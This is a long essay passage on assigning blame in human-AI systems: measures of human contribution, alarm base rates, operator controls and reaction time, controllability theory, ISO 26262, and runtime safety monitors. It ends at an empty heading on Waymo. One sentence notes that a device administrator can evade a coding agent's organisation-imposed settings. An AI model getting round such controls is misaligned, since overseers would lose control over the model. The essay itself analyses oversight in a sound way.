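An average is of little use for assessing one accident, since the operator may have had unusually good or bad information that day. Entropy is also unsuitable, because a single event does not reveal a distribution. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore propose two other measures for cases where the human made the final choice.

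One of them estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares three estimates of the danger: one from the machine's information alone, one from the human's alone, and one that combines both correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's own, the larger the human share. If D is the distance between two estimates (the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then

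human share = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, human)].

The other measure scores how reasonable the chosen action was. It takes the expected payoff U of each available action, given everything the person could know at the time, and compares the chosen action with the best one:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best).

The best action scores 1, and an action that is much worse scores close to 0.

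In Douer and Meyer's worked example, 20% of cases are dangerous, and the machine is somewhat better than the human at spotting them. The machine raises an alarm, which on its own would mean a 72% chance of danger. But the human has seen strong evidence of safety, which on its own would put the chance at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 for the machine's estimate and 0.16 for the human's, so the human share is 79%. The human dismisses the alarm, and the danger turns out to be real. Dismissing the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for acting on it, so the decision scores 1 for reasonableness despite the bad result. A person who dismissed the alarm in every such case would be wrong 8% of the time.

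The human share is high here even though the decision was faultless, which is a good reason to keep the two measures separate. But both measures describe an ideal reasoner with the operator's information, so an operator who dismissed the alarm out of irritation, without looking at the evidence, would get the same scores. The reasonableness score also depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff in the example by ten would raise the score for acting on the alarm from almost 0 to about 20%, although the choice would be the same.

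Douer and Meyer's motivating case is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 when a London trader made unauthorised trades. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk and operations systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that proves correct, given that fraud alarms are so often false. To answer, an investigator would need to know the system's rates of true and false alarms, the employees' ability to detect fraud, and the costs of each kind of mistake. Douer and Meyer do not give these figures for UBS.

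As a hypothetical example, if one trading account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system flags 90% of fraudulent accounts and 5% of honest ones, a flagged account has just under a 2% chance of being fraudulent. An employee who dismisses the warning will nearly always be right. But if a fraud could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a check costs a few thousand, dismissing the warning without a check is still unreasonable, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself excuse the bank. The score for the person who handled the warning also wouldn't settle whether the chief executive should have resigned, because that depends on the duties of someone in charge of the bank's controls.

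### Whether a small share means less blame

Douer and Meyer argue that operators can end up with duties that far exceed their influence. They cite the example of a person in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise a weapon each time a light comes on. This person is in the loop but has no information beyond the light and contributes nothing of their own. Blaming such operators exposes them to unjustified legal liability and needless self-blame. Tort law in some places already divides damages in proportion to each party's contribution, and Douer and Meyer offer their measures as evidence for these decisions.

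*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) found a similar mismatch at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty. The alarm is right 99.975% of the time, and even when the operator doubts it, the chance that the container is empty is 99.8%. Checking in person takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,000. A rational operator should always act on the alarm, so the operator's calculated share is zero.

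Douer and colleagues described a case to five employees in which an operator acted on a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the person in the case had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker largely agreed. The researchers acknowledge that evidence from five people is anecdotal. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also found that participants blamed a human more than an AI, even when the AI had given the instruction.

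The supervisor's reason deserves more weight than the operator's average share of zero implies. In the story, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a container normally lasts four hours. A call to the supervisor might have saved the milk, but the calculation included only two options, obeying the alarm or climbing up to look. But the dairy has about 144 such alarms a day, and the operator had no particular reason to question this one. The operator seems to deserve little blame because of what they could be expected to know and do, not because their average share was zero.

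A low share can also be the operator's own fault. Suppose a doctor has time to examine each patient and would often spot the network's mistakes, but approves every recommendation unread. The doctor's measured share is zero, like that of the person in the isolated room. If a small share reduced blame, operators could protect themselves by not thinking. Even the person in the room may be to blame for agreeing to fire a weapon without knowing its target.

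Shares of blame, unlike shares of damages, do not have to add up to a fixed total. Two snipers who shoot the same victim can each be fully to blame for the death. Likewise, a machine's 90% share does not limit people's blame to 10%, because people chose its training data, its alarm threshold and the ward where it runs. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a record of contributions is evidence about accountability but cannot determine it.

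Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, base blame on what each party should have known, not in proportion to how much each contributed. They consider a system that decides confident cases alone and refers doubtful ones to a human. They hold the human responsible for an error only when the system referred the case and a human working alone would have made the same error. Otherwise, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible. This rightly includes the designer, but it seems harsh on a human who receives a case beyond human ability.

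The most useful evidence about blame may be the difference between the predicted and measured shares. Suppose the predicted share for a rational doctor at one hospital is 60%, but the measured share of the doctors there is 10%. They are neglecting information they could use, perhaps through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it. An investigator should ask whether workload or training explains this. If the predicted share at another hospital is also 10%, the doctors there are contributing about as much as the job allows. Whoever wrote a protocol naming them as the main protection against the network's errors would then be at fault for it.

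## Controls that operators use and what each one requires them to know

Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, so it gives an approval step and a veto the same score. In practice, the two require very different things of an operator. The other common controls, which are taking over, overriding an output, setting limits in advance and reversing an action afterwards, also differ widely in what they require.

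### From approval to reversal

An approval step makes the system wait until the operator agrees. At the digital tumour board, the doctor receives a proposed treatment and accepts or refuses it. To decide well, they must know the patient's condition, the kinds of mistake the system makes, and what will happen after they approve the treatment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists two requirements for such designs: a qualified operator who is actively present, and a system that completes its tasks in a time that fits the operator's intentions. Timing matters because a dose that suited the patient when the doctor approved it may be dangerous a few hours later.

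Approval fails when the operator agrees without checking, and a long queue of requests makes this more likely. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a tool to select the outputs that need review. In hiring, for instance, the tool could clear the system's assessments that are obviously fair, which would give the reviewer more time for the rest. But the reviewer would never see the unfair assessments that the tool cleared by mistake.

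With a stop button, the system acts without waiting for the operator, who watches a display or listens for alarms. The operator has to know what normal operation looks like, in order to recognise a departure from it, and what stopping the system will do. Halting a factory robot in mid-movement is usually harmless, but halting a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. The control fails if the operator notices a problem too late or if stopping creates a new danger.

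Taking over requires more skill, because the operator must then do the job themselves. The US road-safety agency NHTSA describes how this works in a typical lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The driver can switch the system off directly, but braking, signalling or steering sharply may also suspend it, depending on the manufacturer. Displays, chimes or vibrations alert the driver to resume steering. The driver therefore has to know whether they or the system is steering, and habits learned in one car may be wrong for another. Some systems switch themselves off when their sensors detect that the driver isn't paying attention, in one case within five seconds. NHTSA points out that this could leave nobody steering.

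An override replaces one result and leaves the system running. To enter radiotherapy when the system recommends surgery, the doctor needs a view of the case that does not come from the system. Seeing the output first makes such a view harder to form. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then notices mainly the evidence that fits it. One remedy is to show the output only after the person has reached their own judgement. Sterz and colleagues also warn that if operators must file a report for each override, they may leave a result alone because they could not justify changing it. The alert planned for the 2016 tumour-board prototype would have carried this risk because it was to ask for documented reasons.

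Operators set limits in advance, such as a cap on a drug dose, a vehicle's speed or the files that a software agent can change. They have to foresee the conditions in which the system will run, working from a description of the task and perhaps a record of past performance. A dose limit that protects most adults may be far too high for a small child. People can also get round limits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a software agent that writes and runs code, discusses settings that an organisation imposes on all its users. A user who administers the device can evade these settings.

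The last control is reversal, in which the operator learns of a mistake from a log or a complaint, works out what the system did and what has since depended on it, and restores the earlier state. This may not be enough, since deleting a wrong diagnosis from a patient's record does not undo the treatment that another doctor gave because of it. The handbook notes that no control on the user's own machine can take back a sent message, a published document or code uploaded to a shared project, so the agent needs approval before these actions. Surgery also needs approval beforehand because it cannot be undone, however good the hospital's monitoring is afterwards.

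### Whether there is enough time

An operator can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm.

Suppose a delivery robot is 6 seconds from hitting a cyclist. Its remote supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice, 4 to understand the danger and decide to stop the robot, and 1 to press the button. The supervisor therefore presses the button after 8 seconds, 2 seconds after the robot has hit the cyclist.

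A faster button would not help, because noticing, understanding and deciding already take 7 seconds. An alarm that cut noticing to 1 second would reduce the total to 6 seconds, which is still too late. If the alarm also showed the cyclist's position and so halved the 4 seconds needed to understand the situation, the supervisor would press the button after 4 seconds, leaving the robot 2 seconds to brake. In this example, the button works, but the supervisor cannot prevent the harm because they do not know enough in time.

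People can sometimes act before they fully understand a situation. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, even though it takes only a fraction of a second. NHTSA cites one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning. Other studies it cites suggest that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10. A driver may therefore turn the wheel long before they know what is in the next lane.

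The deadline depends on the control. An approval step lets the operator take as long as needed, provided that waiting is harmless, which it isn't for a patient with sepsis. A reversal has to come before the damage becomes permanent. Limits need no quick reaction because the operator sets them in advance. Experiments are needed to measure how long people actually take. If the supervisor could not have finished in time, failing to press the button is not a but-for cause of the collision, though the choice of alarm and the decision to let the robot travel so fast may well be.

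### Power over one thing, knowledge of another

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, distinguishes the ability to move a system from the ability to find out its state. Rudolf Kalman introduced both ideas in the early 1960s. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) defines a system as controllable if someone can drive it from any starting state to any desired state in finite time, and as observable if someone can work out its starting state by measuring its outputs for a while.

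For a linear system, one whose effects simply add up in proportion to their causes, engineers write

dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx.

Here x lists the system's n states, such as speeds or temperatures, u is what the operator does, and y is what the operator sees. The matrix A describes how the states affect one another, B which states the controls reach, and C which states the display shows. *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* (Whalen, Brennan and colleagues, 2013) sets out Kalman's tests, which use the rank of two matrices. The rank is the largest number of columns (or, equally, rows) that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others.

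- The system is controllable if [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.
- The system is observable if the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

B covers the states the operator moves directly. AB and the later terms add states the operator moves indirectly, through the connections in A.

Consider a remote supervisor of two driverless cars whose brake works only on the first car and whose screen shows only the second. The states x₁ and x₂ are the cars' speeds, and neither affects the other. With a semicolon marking a new row, let

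A = [−0.1, 0; 0, −0.2], B = [1; 0] and C = [0, 1].

The controllability matrix is then [1, −0.1; 0, 0] and the observability matrix is [0, 1; 0, −0.2]. Both have rank 1, but two states require rank 2, so the system fails both tests. If the second car drives towards a pedestrian, the supervisor can see it but can brake only the other car. An inspector with a checklist would still find a working brake and a working screen. The supervisor has some power and some knowledge, but they concern different cars, so the supervisor cannot act on what they see. The control and epistemic conditions for moral responsibility therefore have to hold for the same danger.

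Now suppose that the second car follows the first and adjusts its speed to match, so that A = [−0.1, 0; 0.5, −0.5]. Both matrices now have rank 2. Braking the first car also slows the second, and the supervisor can infer the first car's speed from changes in the second's. The supervisor has gained this control and knowledge without any change to the brake or the screen.

A system can pass these tests and still be almost impossible to observe. Whalen and colleagues measure observability on a scale from 0 (unobservable) to 1 (fully observable) by dividing the smallest singular value of OᵀO by the largest, where O is the observability matrix. For the two linked cars, the result is about 0.15. If the second car's response to the first is reduced from 0.5 to 0.01, the result falls to about 0.0001. The rank is still 2, but even a very small error in measuring the second car's speed would make the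 estimate of the first car's speed useless.

Kalman's definition of controllability is both too strict and too lenient for judging an operator's control. It requires that the operator can reach every state, when reaching a safe one may be enough. For example, if one command brakes two identical cars together, the supervisor cannot stop one and let the other continue. The system is therefore uncontrollable in Kalman's sense, even though stopping both cars may be all that safety requires. The definition is too lenient because it requires only that states be reachable in finite time, with no deadline, so a system can count as controllable even when every correction would come too late. The tests also assume that someone knows A, B and C. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, engineers lack an accurate map of the connections, the equations or the exact parameters for most complex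 systems.

### Whether a controller needs a model

An operator who steers by what they see also has to know how the system will respond. A theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) seems to show that this requires a model of the system. The theorem is about regulators, which are devices or agents that keep some outcome steady. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Conant and Ashby concluded that any optimal regulator that is also as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the condition more loosely, requiring only a "homomorphic image" of the system, which can merge several of the system's states into one. For example, a thermostat can treat all temperatures below 19 °C alike and turn on the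 heating.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem does not show that a doctor needs a mental model of a neural network to control it. Their title makes a claim about every good regulator, but Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that they proved it only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The proof also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem also uses "model" in a very weak sense, in which a fixed list pairing each warning light with the right button could count as one.

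Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem using a different idea of a model. In their account, a controller is a good regulator if there is a set of joint states of the controller and its environment that are all acceptable and that the pair never leaves once it is in the set. An observer can then list the environment states paired with each internal state of the controller in this set, and treat that list as the controller's "belief". With the heating on, for example, a thermostat might "believe" that the room is between 19 and 22 °C. The theorem shows that these attributed beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

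But some of these models are trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so this theorem implies that it has a model too, with a single belief that never changes, whereas a detective has to revise their beliefs with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must begin with building a model.

Operators fall between these two extremes. An operator who presses stop whenever a red light comes on needs to know little more than that rule, as long as the light is reliable. If the light can fail, the operator needs knowledge closer to the detective's, including what the machine should be doing and what else could have gone wrong. The theorem also cannot show what an operator knew. Its "beliefs" depend on an observer's interpretation, so an investigator can't infer from years of safe operation that the operator understood the risk.

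### How standards grade controllability

Engineers need a rougher measure that they can apply to ordinary people. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with outside help. It has four classes:

- C0: controllable in general
- C1: simply controllable
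- C2: normally controllable
- C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable

The controllability class C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The class describes drivers in general, so it does not show whether a particular driver who failed to avoid the harm was careless or was one of the 10% or fewer who could not avoid it.

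Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the dangerous situation arises. They then assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D sets the strictest design requirements. Lesser risks need only ordinary quality management. When a failure could kill and the situation is common, C1 gives level B, C2 gives C and C3 gives D.

NHTSA used this method to assess a generic lane-centring system. Level 2 cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road. If lane centring unexpectedly stops working in such a car, the hazard is rated B when the design keeps the driver attentive and D when it does not, even though the electronic fault is the same. Steering too far to one side is rated D even with an attentive driver, presumably because there may be no time to correct it. For the most automated vehicles, Levels 4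 and 5, NHTSA always assumed C3, since some designs have no steering wheel or pedals.

This assessment affects responsibility because a higher level places more demands on the maker. NHTSA's analysts treat inattention as foreseeable misuse, whatever the owner's manual tells drivers to do. A maker who knows that drivers will look away therefore can't justify a weaker design by assuming that they will take over quickly. The driver may still be at fault for looking away, but neither party's fault excuses the other's.

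The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set out a framework for AI systems in general in the 2023 draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, which they published as specification TS 8200 in April 2024. The specification provides for levels of controllability and for testing whether controls work. Its definition of control includes monitoring, in which a controller compares the system's output with the expected output and corrects any mismatch. So a person who can press a button but does not know what output to expect is not exercising control in this sense.

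The draft defines a "control point" as any part of the interface, such as a switch, where someone can apply a control. Transferring control means handing over these points. One controller disengages and another engages, possibly with a confirmation. A lane-centring system that switches off while the driver is looking away has therefore completed only half of a transfer. The draft also counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an engineer following it should treat the situation as dangerous if nobody can tell whether the driver has taken over. The draft does not specify who or what should be the controller, so it cannot be used to identify the person who ought to have been ready.

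### Four conditions for effective oversight

A control that meets an engineering standard can still be operated by someone who is exhausted or does not care. Sterz and colleagues hold that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They consider four conditions necessary and together sufficient for a person to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. A person's intentions are fitting if they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

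A pseudo-option gives the operator no causal power. Sterz and colleagues' examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. An unattractive option, such as a working button that halts a whole production line, can still be real. Whether an option is real can also depend on the emergency. The delivery robot's stop button makes no difference when the cyclist is 6 seconds away, but it would at 20 seconds.

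Someone can lack self-control even with good equipment and information. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, for example, may be so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive. An effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. A racist reviewer of university applications might have power, knowledge and self-control, but use an override to push down candidates of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

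Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it, which are the first three conditions. An overseer who also has fitting intentions is effective. This account gives the right answer about the racist reviewer, who is fully responsible for the harm, and about the supervisor of the two cars, who can't brake the one on the screen.

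The claim is hard to defend when an operator is at fault for not knowing about a danger. Suppose the robots' supervisor mutes the collision alarm to take a private phone call and turns away from the screen. A robot then runs into a cyclist. The stop button worked, there was plenty of time to use it, and the supervisor was awake and sober. But they did not know about the danger, so they lacked epistemic access and, under the definition, were not morally responsible for preventing the collision. That cannot be right, because the supervisor caused their own ignorance. The usual epistemic condition avoids this result by including what a person should have known.

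The other two conditions have the same problem. Sterz and colleagues count intoxication as a possible loss of self-control, so a supervisor who got drunk on duty would escape responsibility. A supervisor who unplugged the stop button to charge a phone would also escape it, because they could no longer stop the system.

Defenders of the definition could apply it to the earlier moment when the supervisor muted the alarm. The supervisor had the power to leave it on, knew what it was for and was in control of themselves. The supervisor was therefore responsible for muting it, and perhaps also for a collision that this made more likely. This repair is plausible, but it needs a rule that the definition lacks, for carrying responsibility forward from an earlier fault to a later harm. Defenders would also have to explain which kinds of ignorance are culpable, since a supervisor who missed the alarm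 because of an undetected hearing problem would have known just as little as the one who muted it.

Without this correction, the four conditions are more useful for designing oversight than for judging it after an accident. A hospital can use them to check whether a doctor will have a working override, enough information and enough rest. But an investigator who finds that one of these was missing still has to determine who removed it.

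## Safeguards that act without the operator

The delivery robot's supervisor needed 8 seconds to stop it but had only 6. When people cannot react in time, the maker can build the robot to brake by itself. The designers' knowledge then matters most for blame. The supervisor had to notice one cyclist at one moment, but the designers have to anticipate, months or years earlier, the kinds of danger the robot will meet.

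### How the main safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit. A program compares each output with a fixed value and reduces or rejects anything beyond it. An infusion pump, for example, may cap each dose at a set amount, whatever the AI recommends. The makers have to know which quantity is dangerous and at what level. If they limit each dose but not the daily total, a series of small doses can still poison the patient.

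Redundancy means duplicating a part so that the system still works if one copy fails. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and each misses 1 obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. But if one in ten misses comes from something that blinds both sensors, such as low sun, both miss about 1 in 1,000. The makers therefore have to foresee what could make the copies fail together. Copying software does not protect against programming mistakes, because every copy contains them. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes a safety design for teams of AI agents in engineering, such shared faults are the main concern about copies failing together in the nuclear industry's digital control systems. The established defence is to give the copies different designs.

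The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a capable but unpredictable controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller can do little more than stop the machine or keep it stable. A runtime monitor watches the machine and selects which controller runs it.

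*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out one rule for the monitor. The monitor predicts what state the machine will be in after the learned controller's next action, then simulates the safe controller taking over from there. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state that the safe controller can maintain, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise the safe controller takes over immediately.

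Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/12, or 33.3 metres. Every tenth of a second, or every 2 metres, a monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time if it didn't brake until the next check. When the obstacle is 36 metres away, waiting would leave 34 metres, which is enough, so the learned controller keeps driving. At 34 metres, waiting would leave only 32, so the monitor brakes and the car stops 0.7 metres short. But the monitor's makers assumed a dry road. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the monitor still follows its rule correctly and brakes at 34 metres, but the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, or 41 km/h.

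Nesti and colleagues used a simpler rule for a small wheeled robot that a neural network drove along a corridor. As obstacles came closer, a safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped the robot. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, the system triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They kept the zones at the robot's sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

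Even a mathematical proof of safety depends on its assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser-based detector that is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

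A driverless car that cannot safely continue may make a minimal-risk stop, which means stopping where a crash is least likely, such as on the hard shoulder. Its makers have to foresee when it should stop and which places are safe. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo robotaxis that could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on its cars and updated their maps, according to NHTSA. These measures keep cars away from floods only where someone has predicted them.

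A clinical model can also abstain, referring a case to a doctor without a recommendation when its estimated confidence falls below a set threshold or the patient differs too much from those in its training data. This works only if the makers know which differences matter and the model can detect them. A model whose records contain no genetic data may not distinguish the patient with a rare genetic predisposition in Bleher and Braun's example from other patients, so it could make a wrong recommendation with high confidence. Bansal and colleagues note that estimates of uncertainty can flag unreliable outputs but cannot guarantee safety. A referral also achieves little if the doctor has no time for the case or doesn't know why the model referred it.

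### How hazard analysis makes failures foreseeable

Engineers try to find failures before they happen. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual steps. Engineers first define the system's boundary by identifying its main parts, its functions and its connections to other systems. They then list the ways it could behave dangerously and rate the risk of each. For each serious risk, they add a safety function, which must be more dependable when the risk is greater. Finally, they test the system against these requirements.

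For the delivery robot, an analyst could take the function "brake for obstacles" and ask what happens if the robot doesn't brake, brakes too late or too weakly, or brakes when there is no obstacle. Unnecessary braking is harmless on an empty pavement but could leave the robot in front of a lorry on a road crossing. The team might require the robot to check that its exit is clear before it enters the road, and to finish crossing before it stops for a minor fault.

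Once the makers have identified in their analysis that the robot could stop on a crossing, and have decided what to do about it, they can't claim ignorance if a lorry hits the robot. They may still have an excuse if they took reasonable precautions. If the hazard was missing from their list, their responsibility depends on whether a competent team would have found it. Porter and colleagues argue that people whose job is to analyse a system can reasonably be expected to understand its behaviour, as long as that behaviour is understandable in principle. A company that keeps its list short to avoid awkward evidence is therefore at fault for not knowing about the hazards it missed.

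### Systems that learn after the analysis

Porter and colleagues argue that a system's learning weakens its makers' responsibility because they lose causal control over what the system does and epistemic grasp of how it does it. In their example of an autonomous car, developing the ability to overtake belongs to the "what", and understanding how the car will use that ability belongs to the "how".

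Engineers decide what a conventional product can do and can explain why it behaves as it does. Vehicles of the same design behave alike, so a regulator can approve a whole fleet after examining one vehicle, and manufacturers don't build the rest if the first is unsafe.

When a system learns in use, approval of its type no longer shows how a particular copy will behave. Porter and colleagues distinguish the system type, which is the common design, from the individual systems built to it. Two copies of a personalised health adviser may start out identical and then learn different habits from their users.

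It also becomes hard to tell a design error from a learning error. Suppose one copy starts recommending dangerously long workouts to a heart patient. The designers may have chosen a poor learning method, or the copy may have learned the wrong thing from its data. If a fresh copy makes the same mistake, the design is probably at fault. If it does so only after the same months of use, both the design and the data contributed. Users may then have helped cause the harm without knowing that they were teaching the system. Porter and colleagues suggest that engineers and users both have a duty to give such systems good examples to learn from, but accept that there would still be some harms for which nobody is accountable.

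This argument applies best to systems that each keep learning on their own. Many makers train a network centrally and send identical software to every machine, so the machines all share any error. Approving the type then still makes sense, but only until the next update. Central training does not make it any easier to understand how the network works.

Porter and colleagues wrote in 2018 that autonomous systems had no established safety engineering framework. *GURU* lists later guidance from European and American aviation authorities that requires independent verification of learned components, although a joint industry standard is still in development. Much recent research instead treats the learned component as untrustworthy from the start. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates "capability" from "authority". The learned controller supplies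 the skill, and a monitor determines how long the controller may keep using it. In Porter and colleagues' terms, this gives makers back some control over what the system does without improving their understanding of how it does it.

A safe controller can rescue a machine only from certain states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the learned controller's freedom depends on how accurately engineers can map those states. If they certify too small a region, the monitor intervenes when it doesn't need to. Bansal and colleagues also prove that the safety layer must not use information from a learned component that the main obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then make both fail. The safety layer may use a learned lane detector whose mistakes do not affect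 that obstacle detector.

Software agents are harder to guard because there is no simple measure of safety comparable to a stopping distance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that holds an agent's changes to a company's cloud systems until they pass an approval procedure. The gate can enforce the procedure strictly, but the judgement that a change is harmless remains probabilistic.

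### When most alarms are false

Clinical alarms raise the same problem as the fraud warnings in the UBS example, because most of them may be false when failures are rare. Suppose a clinical system fails in 1 of 1,000 cases. An alarm detects 95% of the failures and also sounds in 2% of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 cases there are 100 failures, and 95 of them set off the alarm. Of the other 99,900 cases, 1,998 do so too. The share of alarms that are real is

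95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%, or about 1 in 22.

As with the fraud warnings, this does not by itself excuse a doctor who ignores an alarm. If a check reliably catches the failure, it is worth making whenever the possible harm is more than about 22 times as bad as the burden of checking. A fatal overdose is easily that much worse than spending ten minutes on a check.

Whether the doctor is to blame also depends on the number of alarms. A doctor with 50 cases a day will get about one alarm a day, and roughly one alarm a month will be real. If each check takes ten minutes, the doctor has little excuse for skipping it. A supervisor responsible for 5,000 cases a day will get about 105 alarms, which would take more than 17 hours to check. Nobody can check them all in one shift, so most of the blame for a missed failure belongs to whoever set the workload, unless the supervisor ignored a clear sign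 that this alarm was different.

The people who tune the alarm also influence what the doctor can be blamed for. They might cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% by accepting a detection rate of 80%. About 29% of alarms would then be real, and ignoring one would be much harder to excuse. But the system would miss 20 of the 100 failures, up from 5, and a doctor who reasonably relied on it would have no warning of them.

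A second alarm can change the judgement too. If a second tool is as accurate as the first, makes errors independently of it, and also sounds an alarm, the chance of a failure rises from 4.5% to 69%. If both tools read the same faulty sensor, the second alarm barely changes that chance. An investigator therefore needs to know both how many alarms sounded and what the operator had been told about the tools.

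If the safeguard acts on every alarm automatically, the operator cannot ignore a real one, but about 21 of every 22 interventions are unnecessary. Acting on every alarm may be acceptable when the intervention is a brief pause in a factory, but it would be a poor rule for cancelling operations.

### Who answers for a limit

Suppose the infusion pump has a hard limit and a patient needs a larger dose. The doctor enters the dose, the pump doesn't deliver it, and the patient dies before anyone can find another pump. The doctor had no causal power over the dose, but the people who chose the limit did, and they should have known that some patients need more. They are therefore mainly responsible for the limit's effects, along with any hospital manager who approved the pump for a ward where such patients were common.

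*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) develops the earlier position into a general account of delegation. It traces responsibility back to the person who hands a task to the system and to those who "design, constrain and approve" it, even if none of them foresaw the harm. In Porter's view, these people are not always to blame, but they are if they were negligent or ignored moral values when assessing the risk, or if the system's purpose did not justify the risk it imposed. This is stricter than the usual epistemic condition. It is most convincing when makers release a system knowing that it will meet situations they have not imagined, since they can at least foresee that something unforeseen may happen.

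The operator remains responsible for whatever the safeguard leaves to them. In Nesti and colleagues' robot, a person had to acknowledge an emergency stop before the neural network could drive again. Someone who acknowledged the stop without checking for the box would share responsibility for a later collision. An operator who disables a safeguard takes on even more responsibility.

A safety limit can sometimes prevent a better outcome. Porter and colleagues (2018) imagine a health adviser that is not allowed to recommend exercise above a certain threshold. The threshold protects patients from some dangerous advice, but it may rule out a safer or more effective programme that the designers never thought of. Bansal and colleagues found a similar drawback in simulation. In one run with an obstacle in the next lane, an older safety layer made an emergency stop and left the car stranded. Their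 version used lane information, eased off the accelerator and finished the route.

The designers of a limit have to weigh the harm it prevents against the harm it causes. Suppose a dose limit prevents 5 overdoses in every 10,000 patients but denies 20 others a higher dose they need. Whether the limit is justified depends on how badly each group would suffer. Overdoses are easier to trace to a decision, whereas an undertreated patient may seem to have died of the illness. Designers who fear blame therefore have a reason to set limits too low. One compromise is to let a second doctor lift the limit. This would still stop many mistakes, but the doctors would again be responsible for exceeding the limit.

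Public officials can set limits too. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials electronically direct a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. An official who marks the wrong street then contributes to the outcome.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

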